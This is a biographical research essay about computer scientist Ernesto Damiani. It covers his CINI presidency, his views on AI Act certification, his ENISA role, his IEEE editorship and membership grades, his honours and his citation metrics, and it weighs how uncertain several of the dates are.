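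Under CINI's 2012 statute, a governing council with a representative from every member university sets strategy, approves budgets and contracts, and opens or closes laboratories. It elects one of its members as president for the council's three-year term, and nobody may serve more than two terms in a row. The president is CINI's legal representative, coordinates its administration, and chairs the council and a smaller administrative board. The president can therefore influence what CINI discusses and how it carries out decisions, but can't set its strategy alone.

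A revision proposed in 2024 renamed the council the "assembly" and widened the president's powers somewhat. The president would draft a three-year plan with the board, for the assembly to approve. In an emergency, the president could also make decisions that belong to the board, which would then have to ratify them. CINI had probably adopted the revision by September 2025, because an assembly elected the next president and CINI's announcement repeats phrases from the new text.

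### The dates of Damiani's presidency

A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article on Damiani dates his CINI presidency from 2018, but no record of his election confirms this. His curriculum vitae of 6 November 2018, on CINI's website, lists no CINI office. If the Wikipedia date is right, he either took office later that year or left the post off his CV.

The term limits also cast doubt on a 2018 start. Two three-year terms starting in late 2018 would have ended in late 2024, but CINI didn't elect a successor until 11 September 2025. A 2019 start would fit better, although he may have started in 2018 and the council may have stayed on while CINI revised its statute. The number of terms he served is also unconfirmed, but two is most likely.

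Damiani was president of CINI by 2024, when the consortium's minutes of a panel list him in that post. In 2025 the assembly elected Stefano Russo of the University of Naples Federico II as president and Fabio Gadducci of the University of Pisa as vice-president. Neither university nor consortium gives the exact date Russo took over.

The safest description of Damiani is "president of CINI until 2025", although his profile on the website of Women&Tech, an Italian association for women in technology, still listed him as president in March 2026.

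### Certification and the AI Act

The 2024 panel also provides the fullest account of Damiani's views on AI regulation. It was held at Ital-IA, an Italian AI conference, and covered the AI Act, the EU law that sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. CINI's *AI Act*, the minutes of the discussion, records him arguing that there would be no true certification of AI. Businesses would instead have to comply with the law and answer for any model they used, including one they had bought, while public authorities checked their compliance. He reasoned that AI changes too fast for fixed criteria, and that large language models had already transformed what people use it for.

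This is surprising from Damiani, who had just published a scheme for certifying machine learning. He also told the panel that it is difficult to certify how a model was trained, which his own scheme is meant to do. The two positions may be compatible, because the malware detector in his 2023 paper had one narrow task, whereas a language model has many uses and its developers may not know where all its training text came from. He said that text scraped from the web, and even Wikipedia, could lower the quality of a model's answers, and he wanted businesses to document their data and use it responsibly.

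Gabriele Mazzini, whom the panel's chair introduced as the "architect" of the AI Act, agreed that responsibility lies with the producer but was more optimistic about formal assessment. Europe already checks medical devices, including those with machine learning, and he thought the same approach could work for AI. He added that the US Food and Drug Administration had been looking since 2017 for ways to assess products that keep learning. If regulators can do this for medical software, rapid change alone doesn't rule out certification, though a general language model lacks the defined purpose of a medical device.

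Damiani also argued that compliance could give Italian companies a competitive advantage. He gave the example of differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, shared Damiani's doubts about certification but worried about the cost of the rules. He said large companies can afford to comply, while small ones may end up operating outside the law. Damiani answered that universities should provide training and support, which would help with expertise but would still need funding.

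Massimiliano Pucciarelli, of the government's digital agency AGID, told the panel that AGID had worked with CINI for some time under formal agreements. However, no source documents a role for Damiani in Italy's national AI strategy, the *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026*.

### ENISA and the security of AI

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, set up a working group on AI with 15 members and seven observers. Its tasks, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA launches working group on AI cybersecurity*, are to advise the agency, help it map the threats to AI systems, and help it write security guidelines proportionate to the risk. With the group's help, ENISA produced *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Challenges*, which maps the field and the threats to it, according to ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*. The group also commented on a later ENISA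 report by Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow.

Women&Tech's profile describes Damiani as the group's rapporteur, the member who writes up its discussions and conclusions. Human Hall calls him a "speaker" for the group, probably because of a translation error, since the Italian word *relatore* can mean either. ENISA credits the report to the group as a whole, so the evidence for his title comes from biographies, and it is unclear how much of the report he wrote.

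He had already spoken for ENISA about using AI to manage cyber crises, at a conference in Athens on 3–4 June 2019. In Khalifa University's *Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Crisis Management Expertise Shared* (2019), he explained that the victim of a physical attack usually knows who is attacking and how, but the victim of a cyberattack often doesn't. The attacker may have planted the harmful software years earlier. His example was EternalRocks, a worm that can lie dormant for months. Such "sleepers" communicate at random intervals and hide in bursts of ordinary traffic, so a defence that looks for fixed traffic patterns will probably miss them.

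Damiani proposed using neural networks with a long memory to link rare events that happen far apart in time. One strange connection in March and another in June might each look harmless but together match the steps of a known kind of attack. His team in Abu Dhabi was building such a system for mobile networks, using records of when phones connect, which apps they use and how they move between masts.

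The article gives no results. A well-known difficulty with the approach is that attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million phones each day would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. It is also unclear how well a system that matches events to known attacks would recognise a new one.

### Italy's competitiveness in AI

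On 10 March 2026 Damiani took part in an online discussion about Italy's place in AI with Stefano Cerri, an emeritus professor at the University of Montpellier, and Silvia Migliavacca of Banca Mediolanum. The discussion started from an article called "AI and Competitiveness: Italy Cannot Stand By". The announcement, Women&Tech's *AI and Competitiveness* (2026), doesn't name the article's author, nor does any other source, so there is no basis for attributing its argument to Damiani.

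According to the announcement, Italy can't match the billions that other countries are investing in AI. Its strength is its people, since it has trained thousands of young researchers and specialists in recent years. The announcement therefore recommends that Italy concentrate on keeping them and bringing them into its companies by connecting universities, businesses and schools. It says healthcare, tourism, cultural heritage and food production could all benefit. Women&Tech adds that women and men should share equally in this work, because AI reflects the choices of the people who design it.

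The main weakness in this argument is that skilled people also need money. Researchers who can't find well-paid jobs or enough computing power in Italy can move abroad, and other countries will then benefit from training that Italy paid for. Eight months earlier, Manuelli (2025) had argued in *Arriva la legge italiana per l'IA. Ma non non basta* that Italy's AI law might never take effect without dedicated funds, independent authorities and central direction. He proposed spending part of the defence budget on AI with both civilian and military uses, and having state-owned companies lead the way in applying it.

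How far the two views conflict depends on what Italy wants to achieve. Training the largest models takes a great deal of capital, however good the researchers are. Applying existing models in hospitals or on farms takes less, and a shortage of skilled staff may be the bigger obstacle there. Damiani found in his work on TOREADOR that small firms lacked expertise and couldn't afford to buy it, which supports both views.

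## Editorial posts, IEEE membership grade and awards

Damiani's most senior post in academic publishing and professional societies was editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Services Computing* (TSC), from January 2022 until, most probably, December 2025. The journal belongs to the Computer Society of the IEEE, an international engineering society. According to Aiello (2026), in *The Past and Future of IEEE Transactions on Services Computing*, TSC began in 2008 with research on service-oriented architectures and now also covers cloud computing and AI-driven services. Damiani's own research covers a similar range.

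### What an editor-in-chief decides

Reviewers and associate editors give advice on a paper, but the editor-in-chief decides whether to publish it, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *How to Make Peer Review Recommendations and Decisions*. A paper goes through four steps:

1. The editor-in-chief checks that the paper suits the journal. If screening shows a large overlap with published work, the editor-in-chief judges whether it is plagiarism. A paper can fail at this stage, IEEE Computer Society guidelines explain, without going to reviewers.
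2. An associate editor takes charge of the paper and finds reviewers for it.
3. At least two reviewers from outside the editorial board assess it, as IEEE Computer Society policy requires.
4. The associate editor recommends an outcome, and the editor-in-chief has one week to decide.

If two reviewers disagree about a paper on cloud security, the associate editor might recommend a revision, but the editor-in-chief could still reject the paper.

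The editor-in-chief also chooses the associate editors, with the agreement of the society's publications board, and is expected to seek out good papers and settle disputes. The work takes time, and the IEEE Computer Society's *Seeking 2026 Editors in Chief* (2024) required applicants to supply a letter of support from their employer, covering help such as a lighter teaching load.

### Damiani's term at TSC

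The IEEE Computer Society confirmed Damiani as an editor-in-chief for a term from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2024 (*Editors in Chief Confirmed for IEEE CS Society Publications*, 2021). The announcement gave his affiliation as the University of Milan and didn't mention Khalifa University. Khalifa's May 2024 profile, which calls him editor-in-chief, was therefore correct at the time.

Marco Aiello of the University of Stuttgart now holds the post, for a term from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2027, according to the IEEE Computer Society (2025). His editorial as the new editor-in-chief opens the first issue of 2026, as dblp's *IEEE Transactions on Services Computing, Volume 19* (2026) shows, and he still held the post that August.

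That leaves a one-year gap, 2025, which Damiani probably filled. The society had advertised the terms starting in 2022 as three years, renewable for two more, so he could have stayed. In August 2024 it advertised the TSC post with a start date of January 2026. In October 2024 the IEEE Computer Society (2024) named a successor or announced a second term at the four other journals whose editors-in-chief had started new terms on the same day as Damiani, but it named nobody for TSC. Both facts fit a one-year extension, although the society doesn't appear to have announced one. The safest dates to print are "2022–2024", with 2025 marked as probable.

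### Other journals and society offices

Damiani was an associate editor of TSC long before he ran it. SESAR Lab's page *IEEE Transactions on Service Computing* lists him among 29 associate editors. The page describes what TSC "will emphasize", so the list probably dates from around the journal's launch in 2008.

His other editorships are harder to date because the biographies that mention them are undated. IDEX's *Dr. Ernesto Damiani* probably dates from about 2019 or 2020, judging by its citation count. A biography from IRMA, an information management association, describes him in the present tense as principal investigator of TOREADOR, so it probably dates from 2016–2018, when that project ran.

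| Journal | Role | Dates that the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *IEEE Transactions on Services Computing* | Associate editor | From about 2008; still listed about 2019–2020 |
| *IEEE Transactions on Services Computing* | Editor-in-chief | 2022–2024, probably also 2025 |
| *International Journal of Big Data* | Editor-in-chief | In post by about 2018; still listed about 2019–2020 |
| *International Journal of Knowledge and Learning* | Editor-in-chief | In post about 2019–2020 |
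| *IEEE Transactions on Fuzzy Systems* | Associate editor | In post about 2019–2020 |
| *IEEE Transactions on Industrial Informatics* | Member of the editorial board | Some time before May 2024 |

In May 2024 Khalifa University named TSC as the only journal he was then running, and didn't mention the big data journal or the one on knowledge and learning. A current biography shouldn't present those two editorships as continuing.

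He has also held offices in three professional bodies. The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) is an umbrella organisation for national computing societies. Damiani chaired its working group on data semantics (how to represent what data means, so that different systems can use it) for ten years and was vice-chair of another on web data. At the IEEE, he was vice-chair of the technical committee on industrial informatics and secretary of the one on services. According to Khalifa University, he was also vice-chair of the special interest group on applied computing at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Neither source gives years for these posts, but Damiani described the IFIP and IEEE offices in the past tense in November 2018.

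### IEEE Senior Member

Damiani is a Senior Member of the IEEE, the highest grade for which members can apply. It requires at least ten years of professional experience, including several years of significant achievement. IDEX dates his promotion to 2008. His 2018 curriculum vitae and his World Policy Conference profile, online in August 2026, also list him as a Senior Member.

Fellow is a different and much rarer grade, which the IEEE's board of directors confers for an extraordinary record of achievement. Someone else must nominate the candidate. The candidate must already be a Senior Member and needs references from three to five existing Fellows, according to the IEEE Instrumentation and Measurement Society's *IEEE Fellow*. *Fellows*, a guide from the IEEE's power electronics society (PELS), also lists a minimum of five years' membership.

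The number of new Fellows in a year can't exceed 0.1% of the IEEE's voting members at the end of the previous year. The board chose 311 in 2022 (IEEE, 2022), so the society had at least 311,000 voting members.

Each new IEEE Fellow receives a citation, a short statement of the work that earned the grade, but none of Damiani's biographies includes one. Nominations for the newest class, that of 2027, closed on 7 February 2026, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE Fellows*. Its members hold the grade only from January 2027, so that class can't affect his grade in 2026.

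Several biographies call Damiani a "Fellow of the Japanese Society for the Progress of Science", a title unrelated to the IEEE. The name is almost certainly a loose translation of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public agency whose fellowships pay for researchers, including foreign ones, to work in Japan for a limited time. Damiani's visiting post at Tokyo Denki University would fit such a fellowship, although the biographies don't connect the two. For a temporary fellowship, Khalifa University's 2024 wording, that he "has been" a fellow, is better than the World Policy Conference's present tense.

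### Honours

These are Damiani's main honours:

| Year | Honour | Who conferred it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | Distinguished Scientist | ACM | Contributions to computing |
| 2016 | Stephen S. Yau Award | The Services Society and an IEEE conference on web services | Work for the IEEE's technical committee on services computing |
| 2017 | Honorary doctorate | INSA Lyon | Research and teaching on big data |
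| 2021 | Research and Innovation Award | The IEEE's technical committee on homeland security | Technical innovation in homeland security |
| 2023 | Officer of the Order of the Star of Italy | The Italian state | Cooperation between Italy and the UAE |
| 2025 | Research and Innovation Award | The IEEE's technical committee on cyber-humanities | Leadership in combining computer science with the humanities |

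The ACM title is a membership grade between Senior Member and Fellow. Damiani was one of 37 people in the 2008 group, which the ACM announced in February 2009. English biographies often say he "was nominated", as if he had only been a candidate. The phrase probably comes from the Italian *nominato* ("appointed"), which he uses in his curriculum vitae.

The Yau award recognises work for a professional community rather than a research result. Damiani lists it under both the IEEE conference and the Services Society, but Human Hall credits only the society, so it is safer to call it a Services Society award than an IEEE award.

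Damiani's 2021 and 2025 awards have the same title and come from two technical committees of the IEEE's Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society, those for homeland security (TCHS) and cyber-humanities (TCCH). The awards are easy to confuse, especially when a biography gives only the committees' initials. A technical committee is a specialist group within an IEEE society, so its awards rank well below the IEEE's own medals. SESAR Lab reported the first award in July 2021. Damiani received the 2025 award at the IEEE's cyber-humanities conference in Florence.

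In June 2023, SESAR Lab announced that Damiani had been appointed an Officer of the Star of Italy, a state order for people who strengthen Italy's ties with other countries. The lab pointed to his ten years of work on initiatives at Khalifa University. Officer is the second lowest of the order's five ordinary ranks, though the lab described it as "a high decoration". The UAE recognised his work in November 2019 by granting him permanent residence for leading researchers and investors.

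Damiani also lists three older awards. The ACM's applied computing group gave him a service award in 2000. In 2007 he received the Chester-Sall Award, which he and Khalifa University attribute to the IEEE Industrial Electronics Society without giving the reason. The third came from IFIP. Damiani calls it the "Outstanding Service Award" and dates it to 2011, while IRMA lists an "Outstanding Contributions Award" from IFIP's technical committee TC2 in 2012. These could be two awards, but more likely one of the biographies has the name and year slightly wrong.

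### Citation counts and rankings

The h-index combines how much a researcher has published with how often others cite it. It is the largest number *h* for which the researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Someone with five papers cited 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 times has an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations each. The h-index would still be 4 if the first paper had 1,000 citations.

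In June 2018 Damiani's h-index was 49 on Google Scholar and 37 on Scopus. The figures differ because Google Scholar counts citations from academic writing across the web, including theses, preprints and technical reports, while Scopus counts citations from a selected list of journals, conference proceedings and books. Google Scholar therefore listed about twice as many citations of his work. The gap between the h-indices is smaller because many of the extra citations go to papers that are already above the h-index threshold or far below it.

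Later biographies mix the two databases in a way that can mislead:

| Biography | Google Scholar citations | Scopus citations | h-index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damiani, June 2018 | 13,678 | 6,490 | 49 (Google Scholar), 37 (Scopus) |
| IDEX, undated | 16,100 | 6,300 | 34 |
| XPRIZE, undated | 17,000 | 6,700 | 35 |

Damiani's h-index of 34 should be compared with the 37, not the 49, because XPRIZE, a foundation that runs technology competitions, and IDEX both give the h-index straight after the Scopus count. The 34 is still lower than the 2018 figure, which is odd because citations normally accumulate. Scopus may have corrected his record, or the later figures may exclude self-citations.

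The latest dated citation count in Damiani's biographies is SESAR Lab's Google Scholar figure of 18,200 for January 2021, almost six years ago. The count had grown by about 1,750 a year since June 2018. At that rate it would be around 28,500 by December 2026, but this extrapolation is no substitute for looking up the current number.

In 2020 the website Guide2Research ranked computer scientists by their h-index on Google Scholar. It placed Damiani first in the UAE and 1,919th in the world, according to SESAR Lab. In Khalifa University's announcement, Solomon explained that the ranking covered researchers with an h-index of at least 40 and a considerable number of papers on dblp, a computer science bibliography. The announcement gave only the national position, and its headline, "Country's Top Scientist", overstated the result because the ranking covered only computer science and electronics.

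The h-index also favours long careers and large teams, because it doesn't adjust for a researcher's age and gives each co-author full credit for a paper's citations. Damiani had been publishing for more than two decades by 2020, usually with several colleagues. His national rank also depended on which of his two universities the website counted. If it had counted Milan, he would have been ranked against researchers in Italy, which has many more university computing departments than the UAE.
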